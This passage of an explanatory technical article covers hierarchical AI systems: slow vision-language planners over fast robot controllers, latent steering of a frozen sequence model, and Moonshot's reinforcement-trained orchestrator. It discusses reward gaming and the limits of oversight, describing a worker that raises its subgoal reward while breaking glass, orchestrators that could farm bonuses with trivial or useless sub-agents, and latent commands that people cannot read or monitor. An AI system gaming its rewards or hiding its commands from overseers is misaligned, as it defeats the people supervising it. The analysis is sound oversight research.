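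The robot that drives through a crate of glassware has the opposite problem. It responds to its subgoal and reaches the line every time, so it would pass the swap, distance and information tests. The experimenter can freeze the manager, keep training the worker on its own reward, and plot that reward against the task score, which must count broken glass for the plot to show the failure. If the worker's reward rises from −20 to −10 while the share of crates that arrive intact falls from 90% to 20%, the worker is getting better at its subgoals at the expense of the task. HAC's tennis results, which declined as the worker became faster, fit this pattern, although HAC's manager was still learning.

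## Slow planners over fast controllers in robots and language-model agents

Most of the learned hierarchies described so far controlled simulated robots or game characters. Robotics companies have also combined slow and fast networks in physical robots, and AI developers have begun to train language models that delegate tasks to other language models. The robots below mostly learned by imitation, with both layers copying recorded behaviour rather than maximising a reward. A fast layer trained this way can't exploit its subgoal to gain reward, but its actions can still be unaffected by the subgoal.

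### Why these robots have two layers

The slow layer is a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text. It can work out what "clear away the dishes" means in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it is too slow to steer an arm. *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds for RT-2, an early model that turned images and instructions directly into robot actions. RT-2 ran at 1 to 3 Hz with 55 billion parameters and at around 5 Hz with 5 billion, while small policies built for robots run at about 50 Hz. Engineers therefore run the large model as often as they can and use a smaller one to control the joints.

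Jameson made the upper controller slow so that it would have fewer steps to look ahead. In these robots the manager is slow because its computation takes a long time, so a faster chip would be a reason to shorten the interval between its decisions.

Figure's company announcement *Helix* describes a system that controls a humanoid robot's upper body. Seven to nine times a second, a model with 7 billion parameters turns the camera image, the robot's wrist and finger positions and a spoken or written instruction into one latent vector. A second network, the worker, has 80 million parameters. It combines that vector with its own view of the camera images and sets targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, so it takes 22 to 29 steps for each new vector.

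The slow model runs in the background and overwrites the vector in shared memory whenever it has a new one. The fast network therefore never waits, but the vector it reads is always a little out of date. Figure trained the two networks with the same lag between their inputs as when the robot runs, so that the fast one would learn to work with old commands. The fast network also predicts what percentage of the task is complete, which helps the robot move from one instruction to the next, much as a termination function ends an option.

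Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely. Another vision-language model watched the clips and wrote an instruction that would have produced each action. This is hindsight relabelling in words, and because each label describes what the robot did, the recordings contain few examples of a robot disobeying its instruction. Figure then trained both networks together to reproduce the operators' movements, passing the error signal from the fast network back into the slow one. No training term specifies what the vector between them should mean, much as in the FeUdal variant that trained its goals through the worker, although Helix had demonstrations to copy.

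Figure says its robots picked up thousands of household objects they had not handled in training, but it gives no success rates. A commentator's newsletter, *Slow Token, Fast Action* (2026), describes the successor, Helix 02, as three networks. The vision-language model produces its vector at 10 Hz, the second network runs at 200 Hz, and a third, with 10 million parameters, keeps the robot upright at 1,000 Hz. According to the newsletter, the robot worked an eight-hour shift on its own at a residential site in May 2026.

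### GR00T N1 and Hi Robot

NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, *GR00T N1* (2025), has a similar structure but passes much more information from the slow model to the fast one. A vision-language model with 1.34 billion parameters runs at 10 Hz, and an action module produces movements at 120 Hz. The command consists of the vision-language model's features for every piece of the image and the instruction. NVIDIA takes these features from the 12th layer, in the middle of the network, because this was faster than using the last layer and gave higher success rates. The action module starts from random numbers and refines them in four steps into a block of 16 actions, which covers about 0.13 seconds at 120 Hz.

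GR00T N1's action module receives the positions of the robot's joints but no camera images of its own, so Cui and colleagues don't count the model as a true two-speed system. A cup sliding at half a metre per second moves 5 cm in the tenth of a second between two passes of the slow model, and the action module has no information about the movement until the next pass. Helix's fast network receives camera images itself, so it can follow the cup between passes.

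NVIDIA also trained both modules together, on a mix of robot recordings, simulated robots and videos of people. The videos don't record joint commands, so a separate network compares a frame with a later one and infers a code for the movement between them. The action module then learns to produce these codes as if they came from another kind of robot. To adapt the model to a particular robot, NVIDIA freezes the language part of the slow module and trains the rest.

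*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, uses ordinary language as the command instead. Its manager takes an open-ended request such as "Could you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" and the camera images, and writes a short instruction like "pick up one piece of lettuce". The worker receives that instruction, the images and the joint positions, and produces blocks of actions. The manager runs on a one-second timer, but writes a new instruction at once if the user says something.

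Shi and colleagues cut recordings of remotely operated robots into skills lasting one to three seconds and labelled each in words. They then prompted a vision-language model with the scene and the label to generate what a user might have said beforehand. The manager learned to predict the label from the images and the generated request, and the worker learned to reproduce the movements from the images and the label. Both started from the same 3-billion-parameter model but were trained separately.

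| System | Slow layer | Fast layer | Command | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helix | 7 billion parameters, 7–9 Hz | 80 million parameters, 200 Hz | One latent vector | Imitation, both layers together |
| GR00T N1 | 1.34 billion parameters, 10 Hz | Action module, 120 Hz | Features of the images and text | Imitation, both layers together |
| Hi Robot | 3 billion parameters, every second or when the user speaks | Separate model that outputs blocks of actions, at a higher rate | Short written instruction | Imitation, each layer separately |

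### When the scene gives the answer away

Suppose operators record 1,000 demonstrations in a kitchen with a mug and a spoon on the table, and the instruction is always to pick up the mug. A policy can copy these demonstrations perfectly from the camera image alone, so it may well pick up the mug when asked for the spoon. Its training error would not reveal the problem, because the instruction added no information to the image.

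The swap test, with words as subgoals, would reveal the problem. To prevent it, the training data need scenes in which different instructions lead to different actions. GR00T N1's training data include some scenes like this. NVIDIA fine-tuned video generators on its 88 hours of recordings, then used them to generate 827 hours of video from first frames in those recordings and new instructions. From the same first frame, one video shows the right hand putting a cucumber in a basket and another shows the left hand moving a spray bottle. Another model checked eight frames of each video and discarded videos that didn't follow the instruction. NVIDIA wanted more varied data cheaply, but training on such data also increases the policy's loss when it ignores the instruction.

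Shi and colleagues ran something close to an instruction-swap test on physical robots. In one task, a robot clears a table by putting dishes in a bin and rubbish in the trash. All its training recordings showed complete clean-ups. The testers asked for only the rubbish, only the dishes or only "the yellowish things", or interrupted with remarks such as "this is not trash". They ran 20 trials per task for each method, and the scorer did not know which method was running.

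A flat policy, which received the user's request directly, often went back to clearing everything, even after the experimenters added the invented user requests to its training data. The full system followed such requests much more reliably. Its worker was the same kind of policy as the flat one, but the manager first turned "only the yellowish things" into a short command of the kind the worker had practised. For these robots, how well the worker follows a command depends a good deal on whether the command resembles its training labels.

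When Shi and colleagues replaced their manager with GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, performance dropped. They reported that their own manager's accuracy was more than 40% higher on average. GPT-4o often lost track of the situation once the robot started touching things, and sometimes told it to pick up a new object while its gripper was still full. Even though they had limited GPT-4o to the most common skill labels, it still produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle".

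These accuracy scores measure how often the manager's instruction fits the user's request and the scene, not how often the worker carries it out. The best evidence on the worker's compliance comes from trials in which a human expert typed the commands and the worker performed almost flawlessly. Because the expert chose commands that seemed likely to succeed, the trials show compliance with sensible, familiar commands but provide little evidence about unusual ones. They do suggest that most of the system's remaining failures came from the manager. Shi and colleagues add that each layer has information about the other's abilities only from the training examples, and they would like the manager to learn how well the worker completes each command.

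### What the latent vector carried

When the command is a vector, the experimenter can't read it directly. Cui and colleagues investigated what such a vector contains, using a system they built from public parts. The slow model was LLaVA, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and the fast model was a policy already trained to control a simulated arm. A small connecting layer passed one vector from the slow model to the fast one. They tested the system on CALVIN, a benchmark that gives the arm five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before its first failure.

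They first varied how often the slow model ran, from every step of the fast policy to once every 60 steps. The policy may take at most 60 steps over a task, so at the slowest setting the slow model ran only once, at the start. The scores hardly changed, even when the objects moved during the task.

Next, Cui and colleagues compared the vector with the vectors for ordinary words while a blue block moved steadily to the left. Some of the closest words were noise, and the rest named the object, the action and the spatial relation in the instruction. The probabilities of spatial words barely changed as the block moved, and "right" always scored higher than "left". They suspect this is because "right" also means "correct", so even a word-by-word reading of a vector can mislead. They conclude that the slow model mostly passed on the instruction and added very little about the changing scene.

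However, when Cui and colleagues removed the slow model's images, the average score fell from 3.45 to 1.77, which is hard to explain if the vector only repeats the instruction. Perhaps the slow model uses the opening image to work out which object the instruction refers to and then ignores what happens afterwards, but the experiments don't show whether this is so.

To make the vector carry more, they added a training task in which the vector alone had to predict the robot's movement. On 100 test sequences, this raised the score from 3.45 to 4.01. The final comparison used 1,000 sequences and shows a smaller gain:

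| System | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast policy alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With the slow model | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With movement prediction, slow model runs every 10 steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| With movement prediction, slow model runs once | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The slow model adds almost nothing with the standard instructions, but it raises the score by more than half when the instructions use unfamiliar wording. In these systems, the fast policy gets the instruction only through the vector, which replaces its own text encoder. The vector does influence the policy, because a policy that ignored it could hardly complete several different instructions in a row. But running the slow model once per task works as well as running it six times, even with movement prediction. In this system, the slow layer interprets the instruction, and any feedback during the task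 comes from the fast layer.

The fast layer handles that feedback well. In a grasping test, RoboFlamingo, a single large model from earlier work, succeeded in every trial with still objects and in none with moving ones. The small policy alone succeeded in 82% of trials with still objects and 46% to 84% with moving ones, depending on the direction. Cui and colleagues ran all these experiments in simulation with one pair of models, so Helix or GR00T N1 may behave differently.

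### Which layer the error signal should reach

Cui and colleagues also found that the arm failed every task when they trained the connecting layer together with the policy without first aligning the layer to the policy, regardless of how they treated the slow model. The policy had already learned to respond to one kind of input, and the untrained connecting layer gave it a different kind.

Among the versions without movement prediction, fine-tuning the whole slow model gave the best score on standard instructions, 3.53, but only 1.74 on reworded ones. A version that froze the slow model and trained just one additional input symbol scored 3.45 on standard instructions and 2.13 on reworded ones. When the slow layer is trained to suit the fast one, it seems to lose some of the general command of language that was the reason for including it.

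*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) stops the action module's error signal before it reaches the vision-language model, because the untrained module would otherwise disrupt what the larger model has already learned. The larger model instead learns about robot control by predicting actions as discrete symbols, the way it predicts words. In Helix, Figure lets the signal through so that the two layers can adapt to each other, but it hasn't published a comparison with a version that blocks the signal.

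### Steering a frozen model from inside

In the robots above, the manager's command is an input to the worker. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) instead have the manager change the worker's internal activity. The worker is a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next word. It is trained on recordings of the observations and actions of agents that visit coloured places in a certain order. The agents either move on a grid or are simulated four-legged robots. The recordings contain no rewards and no labels for the agents' destinations.

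Kobayashi and colleagues first checked whether the trained model represents these destinations anyway. A simple classifier could read the current destination from the model's internal activity, and it became more accurate as the agent's movements gave more evidence. They then trained one small matrix U for each destination, which changes the activity e in the middle of the network at every step:

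e ← e + U e

Switching on the matrices in the right order made the model complete longer sequences of places, in orders it had not seen in training. The success rate was high, and the model itself needed no retraining.

This still needed labels, so they added a second network, the metacontroller, that learns both the matrices and when to change them. At each step t, it proposes a new code z̃ and a switch value β between 0 and 1:

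zₜ = β z̃ₜ + (1 − β) zₜ₋₁

The old code stays when β is near 0 and gives way to the new one when β is near 1. A decoder turns the code into the matrix U. The metacontroller is trained to help the frozen model predict the recorded actions, with a penalty on how much information the codes carry. During this stage, it receives the whole recording as input, including later steps.

The switch learned to stay close to 0 and jump to almost 1 when the agent changed destination. In option-critic, by contrast, β tends to rise until options last a single step. The information penalty may explain the difference, since it applies to an informative new code but not to keeping the old one. It would then act somewhat like Harb and colleagues' deliberation cost.

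When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together, the switch usually fired only once, at the beginning. This is the same collapse as when one option does everything, and it was not visible in the loss, which was low.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains a new policy while everything else stays frozen. This policy, which can't look ahead, replaces the part of the metacontroller that proposed codes, and it learns from a single reward for completing the whole sequence. It chooses a code only when the switch fires, so each of the manager's decisions lasts for one of the worker's trips between places. If a task needs three places in order and there are four colours, a manager that picks at random gets it right one time in 64, provided the worker always arrives.

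Ordinary reinforcement learning on the sequence model's actions had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a successful sequence. It failed to learn the task within a million episodes, as did the other methods in the comparison, while the full method reached high success rates. The results cover 30 runs, from ten sequence models with three metacontrollers each. One failure bears on Nachum and colleagues' finding that hierarchies help mainly by exploring better. A version that switched at every step also started with a high success rate, so it explored well enough, but it didn't improve. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of working out which of its many decisions had earned the reward.

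They urge caution because their tasks were small and built from exactly the kind of reusable pieces the method looks for. The switch also comes from the recordings and stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so if no recorded agent gave up on a blocked destination, the switch might not hand control back when one is blocked.

### Training a model to delegate

Language-model agents can also have a manager, called the orchestrator, which splits up a task and assigns the pieces to other models, called sub-agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls this the most openly documented industrial example among the systems it covers, and the only one whose developer explicitly discloses training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

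The orchestrator can call a tool itself or create sub-agents that work in parallel. It acts again once the slowest sub-agent finishes, so the number of sub-agent steps between its decisions varies. In one of Moonshot's tests, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps and each sub-agent at most 100, according to Kimi's announcement of the model.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were fixed, earlier versions of the policy, and training treated their answers as observations, the way a robot treats a camera image. Moonshot's reasons are that training both layers together can be unstable and that the final result doesn't show which layer was at fault, since the answer can be right even when a sub-agent made mistakes. Jameson and Kobayashi and colleagues also froze their lower layers. To save computation, Moonshot began with small sub-agents and later moved to larger ones,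 so the orchestrator still had to adapt when its sub-agents changed.

The orchestrator earns this reward:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term scores the solution to the whole task. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. Suppose a half-trained orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time alone and 35% when it delegates. With only the task reward, it would stop delegating and never get better at it. If delegating adds 0.3 to the reward, the average is 0.65 with sub-agents and 0.50 without, so the orchestrator keeps practising. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. If practice has raised the success rate with sub-agents to 60% by then, the orchestrator continues to delegate without the bonus, but if that rate is still below 50%, it goes back to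 working alone.

The second term rewards the share of assigned subtasks that sub-agents complete. It is meant to prevent the orchestrator from creating useless sub-agents, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. It reduces the reward for empty assignments, but an orchestrator could presumably still collect the bonus by assigning very easy subtasks. The final stage of training, which sets both bonuses to zero, is probably the stronger protection, because behavior that only earned a bonus is no longer rewarded.

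Moonshot also measures the length of an episode in critical steps. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + most steps by any sub-agent)

If the orchestrator spends one step creating three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage takes 31 critical steps, although the sub-agents do 52 steps of work. Dividing the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps would reduce the count to 19, so the limit on critical steps favours an even split. But adding ten sub-agents that each spend five steps on nothing would leave the count at 19, so this measure alone would not stop an orchestrator from wasting computation on useless helpers.

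By Moonshot's own figures, the trained swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent on broad search tasks and raised a score combining completeness and accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0%. A swarm can do far more total work than a single agent, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learning to delegate from the benefit of extra computation. An orchestrator with the same sub-agents but no training in delegation would be a better baseline.

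*SwarmBench* (2026) compares models as orchestrators. It measures how many sub-agents run at once on average and how much faster the work finishes than if it were done one piece at a time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but sped up the work no more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Starting many sub-agents is easier to learn than dividing work so that none of them waits or repeats what another has done.

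### Which commands can a person check?

A person can supervise one of these systems through its commands only if they can read the commands and check whether the worker carried them out. The main kinds of command differ in how easy they are to read and to check.

| Command | Example | Can a person read it? | How to check compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | "Pick up one piece of lettuce" (Hi Robot) | Yes | Watch the robot and judge |
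| Target state | A position for the ant (HIRO) | Yes, if it is a few numbers or an image | Measure the distance left |
| Latent vector | Helix, GR00T N1 | Only through another tool, such as a classifier | Change the vector and see what the worker does |

Text commands are the easiest to read. Anyone following Hi Robot's commands would immediately notice "pick up bermuda triangle", while an equally senseless vector in Helix would look like any other. Hi Robot's commands also keep their ordinary meaning, because the labels describe the movements in words and the two layers were trained separately. If both layers were trained together on task reward alone, the commands could lose that meaning and become a code.

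Compliance with a text instruction is harder to measure than progress toward a target state. An observer has to decide whether two leaves count as one piece of lettuce, or whether a crushed tomato counts as picked up. A program can measure the distance to a target state, but that state includes only what the designer specified, as in the example of the broken crate.

People can't read a latent vector directly, so they need some way to decode it. Kobayashi and colleagues could match their codes to destinations because they had built the task and had the correct labels. Cui and colleagues' word comparison recovered the object and the action, but would have misled anyone who took "right" literally. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (2025) describes HyperVLA, in which the slow network writes the parameters of the fast one. The command is then an entire policy,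 which is even harder to interpret.

The rate of commands also affects whether a person can monitor them. Hi Robot issues about one command a second, which a person can just about follow. Helix produces around eight vectors a second, or 28,800 an hour, so a person would need software to keep up even if the vectors were perfectly translated. Orchestrators that write commands in text can also produce too many to follow. Moonshot's can direct up to 100 sub-agents, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each assignment would need 50 minutes to read one round.

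LCB, the design that Cui and colleagues started from, combines a readable command with an efficient one to some extent. Its slow model describes the action in words and also produces a vector, but the fast policy receives only the vector, not the description a person can read. An experimenter could test whether the description and vector agree by recording many descriptions, changing the vector while the scene stays the same, and checking whether the robot's action fits the matching description.
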